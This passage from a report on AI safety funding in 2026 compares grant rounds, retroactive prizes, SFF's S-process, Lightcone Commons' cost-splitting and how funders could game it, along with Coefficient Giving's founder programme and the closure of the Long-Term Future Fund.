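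The model also treats everything GovAI did as the result of one grant, and its ranges exclude the possibility that GovAI made things worse. A fuller model would divide the credit among GovAI's funders and staff, and subtract the value of what they would have done otherwise. One proposal on Manifund is to analyse technical AI safety organisations the way Animal Charity Evaluators analyses animal charities. Publishing the results of such an analysis for several values of each input would help donors see which disagreements change the ranking.

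### The grantmaking.ai round

The 2026 grantmaking.ai round tested whether many small projects could be scored quickly. It offered small grants to projects that reduce existential risk from AI, including career changes by people who had already done some relevant work. According to the rules in Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, three people reviewed the applications: Gavin Leech of Arb Research (who had also been one of Sempere's raters), Ryan Kidd of MATS, and the trader and donor Marcus Abramovitch. Most of each application was public, so anyone could comment. The organisers planned to let the best commenters give away $100,000 of the round's $1 million.

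| Stage | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

If reviewers endorsed none of the applications they screened out, another 347 passed the screening but were not endorsed. As in the peer-review studies, the difficult choices came near the top, among the endorsed projects.

The reviewers can't have looked at most applications in depth. At Sempere's rate, 581 applications would take at least 1,500 hours, and final decisions were due 15 days after the priority review deadline. Brief reviews may have been sensible, because spending five hours on a $5,000 request can cost a noticeable fraction of the grant. But a project may have gone without an endorsement only because it was hard to judge quickly.

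ACX Grants, a general grants programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, had a similar success rate. It funded 42 of 654 applications (6%), according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Alexander told rejected applicants that he had sometimes turned down great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. He had passed over several AI alignment applications for the same reason in the previous round, according to *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024). A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the rejected projects were bad.

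The organisers of grantmaking.ai published a retrospective on 14 August, about two weeks after the decisions and too early to know how any project had turned out. According to Manifund, they wrote that they had many ideas for the future but needed time to settle their plans. Before the round, they had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if it went well. By 1 November they had not announced a second round.

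Manifund has also let members of the effective altruism community choose which projects to fund. Its EA Community Choice programme gave them an anonymous donor's money to divide among projects in AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, and a matching pool topped up their gifts using quadratic funding. One participant and his partner spent three evenings sorting the list and gave the most to projects they both considered outstanding. They were surprised by how often they disagreed. He found the AI proposals less convincing than the animal welfare ones, and wondered whether this was because he doubted that AI was a unique danger.

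A vote like this combines judgements about a project's quality with disagreements about which causes matter, while three specialists who all want to reduce risk from AI avoid those disagreements. Voters could also give money to their own projects. According to the same participant, most gave themselves nothing, but a handful gave themselves everything. The vote could still bring in information that three reviewers lack, for instance from people who have worked with an applicant. Testing this would require running both methods on the same applications and checking the results a few years later.

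### Paying for results afterwards

Instead of predicting which projects will succeed, a funder can offer a retroactive prize, which pays people for finished work that turned out to be valuable. This could correct an early mistake, because a project that every evaluator ranked low can still win. But the researchers need another source of income until the prize is awarded.

Impact certificates are meant to solve this. Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 and sells an investor half of any future prize for that amount. If a funder later decides that the work was worth $100,000, the researcher and the investor get $50,000 each. If the work fails, the investor loses the $20,000. The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is 40%, so buying the share amounts to forecasting a higher chance, and investors have a reason to forecast well because their own money is at risk.

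Austin Chen, who was both an investor and a judge in a trial with forecasting projects, said that the investors, himself included, had been "not very" good at picking winners. He wrote in *Austin's Scores* that three projects accounted for almost all of the value. He had liked one of them from the start, but he had thought another too geeky to be finished, and the third, a website called Base Rate Times, had looked to him like a scam.

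Two of the trial's three successes had made a bad first impression on Austin, which supports letting results override first impressions. But the later scores were uncertain too. He thought somebody could persuade him to double or halve any of his valuations, though he was more confident about their order. He also noticed that he was influenced by how much money and time a project had used, which would reward people for using more of both. Much of the judging was about whether people had delivered what they promised, and that is easier to check than whether the work did any good. AI safety projects would be harder to judge than forecasting tools, because nobody can observe an accident that a project prevented.

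Certificates also encourage investors to back dangerous projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm. On average it does $100,000 of net harm, but an investor who pays $20,000 for half of the $100,000 prize for success can expect $25,000 back, because investors don't have to pay for the harm. The funder could refuse to reward work that was reckless when it began, even if it ended well, but this would deter investors only if they believed the funder would keep to it.

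The Corrigibility Research Fund has used the simpler form, without investors. By September 2026 it had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work and hoped to pay at least $60,000 more in December, according to Manifund. These prizes reward researchers whom other funders may have missed. To show that the prizes correct earlier rankings, the fund would need to report how many winners had previously been refused funding.

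SFF has announced a much larger prize, of $5 million to $20 million, for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. SFF has chosen the result it wants and leaves others to work out how to achieve it. This approach works well when funders can describe a gap but don't know who could fill it. SFF will also consider grants towards planned inspections, which helps anyone who can't afford to wait for the prize.

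### Checking whether scores mean anything

Funders could check their scores by seeing whether separate raters agree, comparing raters' forecasts with what happened, and tracking both the projects they funded and the ones they rejected.

Agreement between evaluators is the easiest to measure, but Sempere's experiment is one of the few attempts. It involved six people who mostly knew the same grants and had talked to one another by the end. A larger test would mainly require two people to score the same applications before discussing them. If grantmaking.ai's three reviewers recorded separate opinions, somebody could run this test on the existing round.

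Open Philanthropy has done the most useful work on forecasts. Its staff made predictions about their grants, each with a probability, and later recorded what happened. The average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) is the Brier score. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, which breaks down as

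0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of the events)

The low first term means that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The second term measures how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't, and by that measure they removed only about 15% of the uncertainty (0.037/0.250). Usually the same person wrote and scored the prediction, which may have made the results look better than they were. A prediction about a grantee's progress can also come true even if the grant did no good.

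Funders follow up on some of the projects they pay for. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects grantees' own reports on what they did, but many never replied, and people whose projects failed may be less likely to reply. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* discusses both Manifund's successes and grants that were poor fits. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million and includes the reasons for them. An outsider could check how often those reasons proved correct in a random sample of the grants.

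Funders tend to prefer using examples to show the value of their grants. When raising money for 2026, Manifund argued that a few successes could prove the value of its regranting, because a few grants produce most of the value in giving. One big enough success can justify the cost of a whole programme, but it can't show that the regrantors chose well, because a funder who gave money to every applicant would have funded the same project.

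Rejected projects are the largest omission. Without them, a funder can't tell whether the low scores were deserved, or whether the projects went ahead with somebody else's money. The grantmaking.ai round is unusually well suited to studying this, because its applications are mostly public and its grantees agreed to post quarterly updates. Somebody could compare the 33 funded projects with the 58 that reviewers endorsed but the round couldn't afford. With so few projects, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations. It also couldn't separate the effect of the money from the reviewers' skill in choosing the 33. A partial lottery in the next round would separate the two, and the organisers could pay applicants who lost a few hundred dollars each to report what they did instead.

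## The S-process and Lightcone Commons, shared funding rounds in practice

The reviewers for grantmaking.ai all wanted to reduce the same risks and had a single fund to divide. Larger donors often disagree about what matters, and few have time to read hundreds of applications. SFF has run shared rounds for such donors since 2019, using a procedure it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Lightcone Commons, a platform Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, offers a revised version of the S-process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year.

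### From curves to grants

For the 2026 round, applicants had to send the Survival and Flourishing Fund a form by 22 April. Evaluators then skimmed the applications and claimed the ones they wanted to investigate.

An evaluator rates each applicant with a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve has three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and an optional bend that makes the value fall faster early or late. Only the comparison between applicants matters, so evaluators change nothing if they double the height of all of their curves.

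Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to group A at 10 and the first dollar to group B at 6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $500,000 for A and $1 million for B. The first $200,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. Any further money is split between them. If the evaluator has $400,000 to allocate, A gets about $246,000 and B about $154,000, at which point another dollar to either is worth about 5.1.

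This avoids the mistake of ranking whole projects by their total value. But a curve that starts at its highest point can't describe a project that achieves little until it can afford a full team. Evaluators can also draw curves that don't match their opinions. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, one experienced evaluator's curves in 2026 at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after a colleague objected, though a commenter who may have been that evaluator said the figure had made more sense in context.

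Next, the evaluators meet to compare curves. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic they want to discuss and the topics with the most votes come first (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.

The funders then read the evaluators' notes, watch recordings of the discussions, and draw the same kind of curve for each evaluator. A funder might put a high value on the first million dollars that one evaluator allocates and then prefer that another evaluator allocate further money.

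Finally, the software distributes the money in small steps, for example $1,000 at a time. At each step, a funder gives $1,000 to the evaluator where it places the highest value on an additional dollar, and that evaluator uses the same rule to choose an applicant. The applicant now needs money a little less, so the next evaluator to take a turn may prefer a different applicant. The funders can adjust the results before any grants are made.

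### Backing from one evaluator

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, so an applicant doesn't need the support of most evaluators. In that round, the biosecurity group SecureBio received $754,000 entirely on the recommendation of one of three panels. The company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 although at least two evaluators publicly disowned it.

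SFF also includes an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of everybody else's. In 2025 it allocated $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round. It provided $676,000 of the $919,000 that SFF recommended for FAR.AI, but nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.6 million from the human evaluators. Averaging everyone's opinions would therefore probably have produced a different list of grants. The difference may be smaller than these two cases suggest, because the artificial evaluator also gives nothing to a group when other evaluators have already given it as much as the average curve calls for.

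Letting one enthusiast decide makes sense for ordinary research, where missing a good project is usually a worse mistake than funding a bad one. But it offers little protection against a project that could do serious harm, unless a funder notices the problem and intervenes.

The same freedom makes the totals hard to predict. In 2025, SFF divided its evaluators into a main panel and two smaller panels focused on fairness and freedom, and estimated how much each would allocate.

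| Panel | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |

The freedom panel allocated at least three times what SFF had expected, but not all of it went to work on freedom. Applications that mentioned freedom, including those that also mentioned fairness, received $11.82 million from all the evaluators combined, so at least $2.2 million of the freedom panel's money went to other subjects. Applications that mentioned only fairness received $3.6 million, twice the fairness panel's allocation. SFF acknowledged that evaluators had substantially crossed the boundaries between subjects. An applicant would have learned little from the estimate for its own subject, because its funding depended on how much Tallinn trusted the evaluators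 who liked its application.

### Money before the round ends

A group with two months of money left can't wait for an annual round, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives some individuals, called speculators, their own budgets for fast grants. SFF later deducts these speculation grants from the final awards. If the evaluators recommend $300,000 for a group that has already received $50,000, the group gets another $250,000. If they recommend only $30,000, the group keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. SFF adds to speculators' budgets over time by settling adjustments it calls "impact futures".

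In 2025, the final recommendations covered about $7.1 million of earlier speculation grants. In seven cases, the speculators had given more than the evaluators later recommended, by $590,000 in total. These figures leave out any group that received a speculation grant but no later recommendation, so they overstate how often speculators and evaluators agreed.

Speculators also influence which applications the evaluators see. An application normally needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the round, although evaluators can now add other applications. Habryka dropped this filter from Lightcone Commons and made the repayment of fast grants more explicit. If somebody gives a project $10,000 from a fast-grant budget, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to the project goes back into that budget. If the round gives the project nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to give.

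This rule lets a grantor take a chance on an unusual project and recover the money if others later agree. But the easiest way to keep a budget intact is to choose projects the round would have funded anyway, which gets them money a few months sooner but doesn't fill a funding gap. Habryka suggests that funders also repay part of the cost of grants that nearly succeeded in the round. That would weaken the incentive to choose safe projects, though a grantor would still do better by predicting the evaluators' tastes than by disagreeing with them.

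### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons replaces the S-process's turns with a simpler rule. Each funder enters a *funding order*, such as "fund X until it has $100,000, then Y". Evaluators enter orders too, and a funder can list evaluators as well as projects. When two funders want to pay for the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants to stop earlier, the other pays the rest.

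Suppose funder F1 has $200,000 and wants X to have up to $100,000, then Y up to $100,000. Funder F2 has $100,000 and wants X to have up to $150,000, then Z whatever is left. F1's budget is twice as large, so it pays $66,700 of the first $100,000 for X, and F2 pays $33,300. F2 then pays for the next $50,000 alone and has $16,700 left for Z. F1 pays $100,000 for Y and has $33,300 left.

| What the funders do | X receives | Y receives | Z receives | F1 has left |
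|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give separately | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Split costs honestly | $150,000 | $100,000 | $16,700 | $33,300 |
| Split costs, but F1 leaves X off its list | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

When they give separately, X gets $50,000 more than even its keenest supporter wanted, and Z gets nothing. If they split the cost instead, they save that $50,000. Lightcone Commons charges funders a 5% fee, made up of 2% for the evaluators whose advice they follow and 3% for the platform. The fee on the shared grants would be $13,300, well below the saving. Two funders who never like the same projects would pay the fee without saving anything, though they would still get the evaluations and the paperwork.

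### Leaving a favourite off the list

The last row of the table shows how F1 can gain by being dishonest. If F1 leaves X off its list, F2 puts its whole $100,000 into X, which is as much as F1 wanted X to have. F1 therefore gets the same result and saves $66,700. F2 is the only funder of X, X receives $50,000 less, and Z receives nothing.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Habryka accepts that the system isn't perfect but thinks honest funders will do well enough. Mowshowitz adds that funders could game it only in ways that would be obvious to the others, which would defeat the purpose. He says SFF has an unusually good record of getting people to agree not to game the system and of excluding those who try.

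The platform's procedure partly supports these replies. Every funder can see evaluators' funding orders by default, and whenever a funder changes its final budget or order, the others can respond before anything becomes final. If F1 drops X at the last moment, F2 can drop it too and give everything to Z. X, F1's favourite project, then gets nothing. This threat may be enough to deter F1, but it works by returning both funders to the waiting game that the platform is meant to end.

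But leaving X out looks the same as honestly disliking it. The other funders can tell the difference only if F1 or its evaluator has praised X before, or if F1 behaves suspiciously over several rounds. A dozen people who have known one another for years might notice this, but it's less likely to be noticed among the newly rich employees of AI companies who Mowshowitz hopes will join, because nobody will have a record of what they usually like.

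A funder can also save money by bringing only part of its budget into the round, without hiding any preference. Suppose F1 joins with $100,000 and keeps the other $100,000 outside. Its budget in the round now equals F2's, so it pays only half of the first $100,000 for X. F2 has to put its entire budget into X, and Z gets nothing. F1 then gives Y $50,000 inside the round and $50,000 outside it, and has $50,000 left instead of $33,300. F1 saves $16,700, the same amount that Z loses. Nobody could confidently call this cheating, because funders are free to join with any amount and many have good reasons to keep some money back.

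Applicants could also improve their position by accepting a matching pledge. Since 2025 SFF has made part of its awards conditional on a group raising money elsewhere, and in that year's round the software raised the evaluation of applicants who accepted this condition. Applicants chose their own matching rate. The Flourishing Future Foundation had to raise only $90,000 to claim its full $270,000, while FAR.AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to claim $719,000. The condition is most useful when it persuades new donors to give. A group that was going to raise the money anyway could accept the condition, get a better evaluation and bring in nothing extra. Habryka removed the automatic boost, so evaluators on his platform have to judge whether a match would attract new money.

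### Twice the expected money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, compared with its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Of thirteen rounds from 2019 to 2026, ten finished above the top of the estimate and none below the bottom. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records the earlier totals.

| Round | Estimate | Total | Above the top of the estimate |
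|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $9m–$21m | $21.3m, including $9.6m from Lightspeed Grants | 1% |
| 2024 | $5m–$15m | $19.9m | 32% |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.9m | 75% |
| 2026 | $14m–$28m | $63.6m | 127% |

The individual recommendations on SFF's list for 2026 add up to slightly less, $63.13 million. A similar difference in 2025 came from speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations, which is probably the cause this time too. Tallinn's share of the 2026 total is $34.1 million, including $9 million in matching pledges, and Dustin Moskovitz's is $29 million.

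Tallinn's contribution is almost the same as in 2025, when he was the only funder and SFF recommended $34.3 million, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. But Moskovitz's arrival doesn't fully explain the bad estimate, because Tallinn's money alone would have exceeded $28 million.

A low estimate can mislead people outside the round. A donor who expected SFF to give at most $28 million might have set money aside for groups that SFF then funded, or advised a promising applicant not to rely on SFF. The error arises partly because funders decide last. This protects them from evaluators who try to game the process, but it also means that nobody, including the evaluators, knows the budget until the end. SFF could reduce the problem by publishing a wider range based on the errors in its past estimates.

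The two donors share the cost of 70 of the 115 recommendations, and Tallinn pays for the other 45 alone. Moskovitz's part of the shared costs varies from less than 1% for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to 98% for Dovetail, a research group. It would have been 46% each time if they had split every shared cost in proportion to their totals. The S-process would produce this variation if the two men trusted different evaluators, though they may also have adjusted some amounts by hand.

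The largest recommendation, $3.7 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs and which was about to open a rival platform. This counts in SFF's favour, because an institution that wanted to protect its own position would probably have recommended less. It also shows how small this circle of donors, evaluators and grantees is.

SFF's attempt to limit advocacy caused the sharpest dispute of the round because it delayed fast grants that campaigners expected. In a comment on *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from the same round said SFF had asked him not to write about what concerned him most until it settled a final policy in September. The final list of grants includes some campaigners, such as PauseAI Global, which received about $1.5 million and wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The list doesn't show how many other applicants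 gave up or ran short of money while they waited for the policy.

### Thirty hours for $63 million

SFF told its evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. If all twelve had kept to that, they would have directed about $175,000 for each hour they worked. SFF suggested one hour for skimming the applications, which would have allowed 18 seconds for each of 200. Mowshowitz, who has now evaluated for SFF four times, says he always spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still feels short of time. He thought the 2026 process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, even though the tools had improved and there were much better projects to fund.

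*SFF is very suboptimal* blames poor software for some of the wasted time. Its author, another of the 2026 evaluators, reported that the software deleted edits, hid the names applicants gave their projects and made it hard to move between applications. The applications were so long that the author probably read none in full. The author guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. If the true figure were close to half, improving the process would do at least as much good as doubling the round's budget. The author made this guess before the 2026 grants were final and expected most other evaluators to be less pessimistic.

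SFF's administrators disputed several details. Their records showed only one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that the program had cut short. Staff had chosen the confusing project names by hand to tell similar organisations apart. The administrators also said that proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year, and that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so many applicants didn't have to wait for the whole process. They were reluctant to shorten the form because an easier one would attract careless applications that compete with careful ones for evaluators' attention.

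The administrators' argument about the form is reasonable if every evaluator has to look at every application. Lightcone Commons removes that requirement, so it can use a form with only four required sections. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and keep their existing priorities from one round to the next. Habryka still expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours preparing and another 20 to 30 hours in each round.

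When the work is divided this way, somebody has to decide which applications an evaluator sees first. Staff at Lightcone Commons give each application several ratings from one to five stars and add the result of a test for AI-written text. A commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's own preferences. They could, because a specialist with 25 hours to spare will probably skip most one-star applications. Habryka could measure the effect by hiding the stars on a random sample of applications and checking whether evaluators rank them differently.

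### Lightcone's first round

In July, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Eight funders had made tentative offers.

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| First anonymous donor | at least $3m |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2m |
| LTFF | about $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m |
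| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $0.2m |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $0.1m |

These offers total about $24.3 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also paid for SFF's round, account for 62% of it. The managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund also heads the LTFF and was one of the evaluators. The first round therefore brought in fewer independent judgements than a list of eight funders suggests.

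Tallinn's condition gave the others a reason to join, but it also made the round fragile. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the remaining offers would have totalled about $9.3 million, and the round could have lost Tallinn's $10 million too. Nobody has to commit money until the end, when each funder promises to send its grants within two months. Habryka bans any funder that misses that deadline. The ban is a serious penalty for a foundation that gives every year, but a donor who planned to take part only once would lose very little.

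Applications closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons planned to announce its recommendations around 23 October. No list of grants appears to have been public by mid-November, so it's impossible to say whether funders shared the cost of many grants or whether anyone tried to avoid paying a share. Manifund later estimated that the platform would give $45 million in 2026. Since the second round isn't due to finish until around 23 January 2027, this implies that the first round grew to about twice the size Habryka had predicted.

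One commenter on the launch objected that applicants would have to wait two months if they applied just before a deadline and five if they applied just after it. If applications arrived evenly through the year, the average wait would be three and a half months. Habryka answered that only the first round needed the early deadline, and that the average would later fall to about two months. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and to make decisions in two or three weeks. Even the slower timetable would be faster than SFF's main round, where applicants wait five months after the deadline and one who just misses it could wait nearly a year and a half. Direct grants matter more than these timetables to a team deciding whether to accept other jobs. Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least some money within two weeks, but he expected few direct grants in the first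 round.

Two shared rounds can also duplicate each other's grants. In 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time with similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. To avoid duplication, SFF let Lightspeed decide first and then counted its awards as money the applicants already had. The 2026 timetable allowed the same solution, because SFF was due to finish in September and Lightcone Commons about a month later.

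### Work that no application describes

Shared rounds work best when several donors already like the same project and each would otherwise have to guess what the others will do. They also save applicants from filling in a separate form for each funder. Lightcone Commons brought in recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a project that one of them couldn't afford can reach other donors, and its founder has to do little more than check a document. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps in a smaller way. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could fund them.

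Most AI safety money still goes through other channels. Manifund estimates that SFF and Lightcone Commons together will give $109 million in 2026, about 6% of what the thirteen funders and platforms expect to give. Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, has personally contributed to both rounds, but most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends don't pass through either. A shared round can avoid funding the same project as Coefficient Giving only if its evaluators know what Coefficient Giving has already promised, and the 2026 evaluators often didn't know.

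Neither system can fund a project that nobody has thought of, but both allow grants without an application. Since 2024, SFF has had a committee that makes grants on its own initiative, and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can recommend any organisation or person. But active grantmaking is slow, and an evaluator with 20 to 30 hours a quarter and hundreds of finished applications to read will rarely do it. Funders who want it done will have to pay somebody for the time, possibly through Lightcone Commons' direct grants.

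Better software won't make the evaluators' judgements correct either. Both systems allocate money according to how much funders trust each evaluator. On Lightcone Commons that trust also determines the evaluator's income, since someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This gives evaluators a reason to explain themselves clearly and to debate one another in front of the funders. But a persuasive evaluator earns the same whether their grants succeed or fail, at least until a funder reviews the results. Habryka recommends that a funder who doesn't know the evaluators spend about ten hours reading their work and watching them debate. The funder would probably learn more in less time from a short record of what each evaluator predicted for earlier grants and what happened.

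## Coordinators, from lead funders to pooled government programmes

Some organisations decide what work the field is missing and then look for people to do it. Coefficient Giving does this with the most money. When advertising for more than ten grantmakers and generalists, Coefficient Giving (2026) told candidates that it would consider itself responsible if funding could have prevented a global catastrophe caused by AI or biotechnology but didn't. Incubators, smaller funds and governments also look for missing work, with less money but sometimes with better information.

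### A funder's list of wanted research

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. Its staff and their technical advisers listed 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough.

Coefficient Giving's list starred eight areas that it especially wanted to fund, including control evaluations, which test whether misaligned AI systems could work together to escape human oversight. It marked three other areas as having a high bar and advised researchers to avoid them if they had a choice. Most of the expert lists did not say what to avoid.

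The call was also meant to reduce crowding. It covered new ways to find the features inside a model, especially alternatives to sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool of sparse coding research, which had the most papers in Arb Research's count of interpretability work. Funding alternatives gives researchers who know the popular method a reason to work on something else.

Two of the three discouraged areas were entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI. This is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's statements elsewhere in the call that it was far from confident any existing technique would keep working on systems much more capable than humans, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. A high bar could still be right if most proposals for new approaches are weak, or if few evaluators can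 recognise a good one. But a researcher with an unusual idea would probably have read the high bar as advice to work on something else.

Coefficient Giving said that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and that nobody should treat those areas as objectively the most important. It also described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. To encourage applications, it asked for only 300 words at first and promised a reply within two weeks.

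According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the team behind the call made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. That total includes grants from outside the call, so it doesn't show which of the 21 areas gained researchers. Working that out would require the number of applications and awards in each area, and what the winners had worked on before. This information would also help other funders, because an area that attracted many weak proposals needs a different remedy from one that attracted none.

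### From open calls to founders

Coefficient Giving ran a separate call for proposals on AI governance, covering six subjects from law to international agreements. Staff could recommend strong applications to Good Ventures and more than 20 other philanthropists. They had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. The *Request for Proposals* says they wanted more time to find and fill gaps themselves.

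The closed call had discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. Less than eight months later, Coefficient Giving was publicly asking people to found organisations that might eventually spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explains why it is expanding this work urgently. AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and a new organisation needs time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to it now than in two years. If many new donors arrive, there should also be more organisations ready to use their money well.

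Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions for the same reasons. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation about it. Requiring fewer approvals makes sense for most research, but not for work that could itself be dangerous.

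Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's public call for founders, opened on 9 September 2026. *About Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, and says that AI has critical, basic problems "that no one owns". Coefficient Giving listed initiatives it wants started, though founders can propose others. It offers funding in three sizes.

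| Tier | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching an organisation and expanding it over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | A new organisation with an outstanding team, or the growth of a proven one |

The tiers let a funder try many ideas cheaply. If it gives twenty teams $500,000 each, then another $5 million each to the three that do well, it spends $25 million, compared with $100 million if it had given every team $5 million at the start. This approach depends on early progress predicting later results. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will get little feedback and that an avoided catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure, so some of the seventeen teams that receive no further funding may have been better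 than they looked.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders also guards against duplication by strongly recommending that they first talk to anyone who might already be working on their problem. It calls this a good use of a pre-seed grant. Founders may find that it would be better to start a team inside an existing organisation, and Coefficient Giving will consider funding that instead. A pre-seed grant that leads to this outcome has been well spent. But founders who have just spent a year on an idea are not the most impartial judges of whether it is needed, so the grantmaker should talk to the existing organisations too.

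Even the shortest of these grants was meant to run for nine months, so nobody will know before mid-2027 whether Tailwind has created organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist. It may never be clear how many good founders Tailwind missed. The software removes submissions that look AI-generated or unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, and Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer the rest.

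### Handing work to other funders

A lead funder can also coordinate by handing part of its work to another organisation. Coefficient Giving used to run a programme that paid for degrees, internships and independent study for people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 it began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact while keeping the final decision for itself, according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. It handed the programme to BlueDot on 4 September, with a grant to support it. The months of joint evaluation gave BlueDot a chance to learn how Coefficient Giving made decisions, which it wouldn't have had if Coefficient Giving had simply closed the programme.

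Applicants probably get faster answers now. Coefficient Giving aimed to decide within six weeks under the old programme, and BlueDot takes 12 days on average. But BlueDot's career grants are only for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, while the old programme was open to any career that might improve the long-term future, so someone training to work on nuclear policy could now be ineligible.

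The old programme also had a rule to limit displacement, under which staff might turn down a promising applicant who could get equivalent support elsewhere. Of the four recipients whose stories Coefficient Giving published, one estimated what the money changed. Bryce Cai, who now evaluates AI systems at the biosecurity group SecureBio, thought he would have moved into AI safety several months later without the grant. If that is typical, a career grant mostly adds months of work, and an evaluator who credits it with the recipient's whole career overestimates its effect many times over.

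The Long-Term Future Fund gave up its role more abruptly. In late 2024 one of its managers had argued that the field needed the fund because most big funders only made grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and others accepted applications only at certain times of year. She or he estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of work, and doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the fund did. Earlier plans to replace it had mostly failed.

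By August 2026 the managers had changed their minds. In LTFF's closing announcement, its outgoing lead wrote that other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do. He also said that the grants he liked most were often the most legally awkward. They went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy, and they created risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. New funders had therefore filled part of the gap, but unusual grants were still hard to make.

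The host's grantmaking arm, EA Funds, opened the Transformative AI Fund as a replacement, with a full-time head. The new fund will mainly make grants below $150,000 to new projects. The old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. At that average, the roughly $900,000 the new fund inherited would pay for 21 grants. The old fund used to make 100 to 200 a year, so the new one can't take over its role without raising much more money.

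According to Manifund, no grants from the new fund had appeared in its host's public database by 1 November, and the application form warned of slow replies. The host hadn't yet added that quarter's grants from any of its funds, so the new fund may already have made some. The first quarterly report is due before the end of the year.

The closure also affected donors who relied on others' judgement. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 this fund for individual donors had taken advice from two organisations, through the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Both of those funds are closing. The Risks and Resilience Fund used two advisers to protect donors from the failings of either one, but this didn't help when both decided to stop at about the same time.

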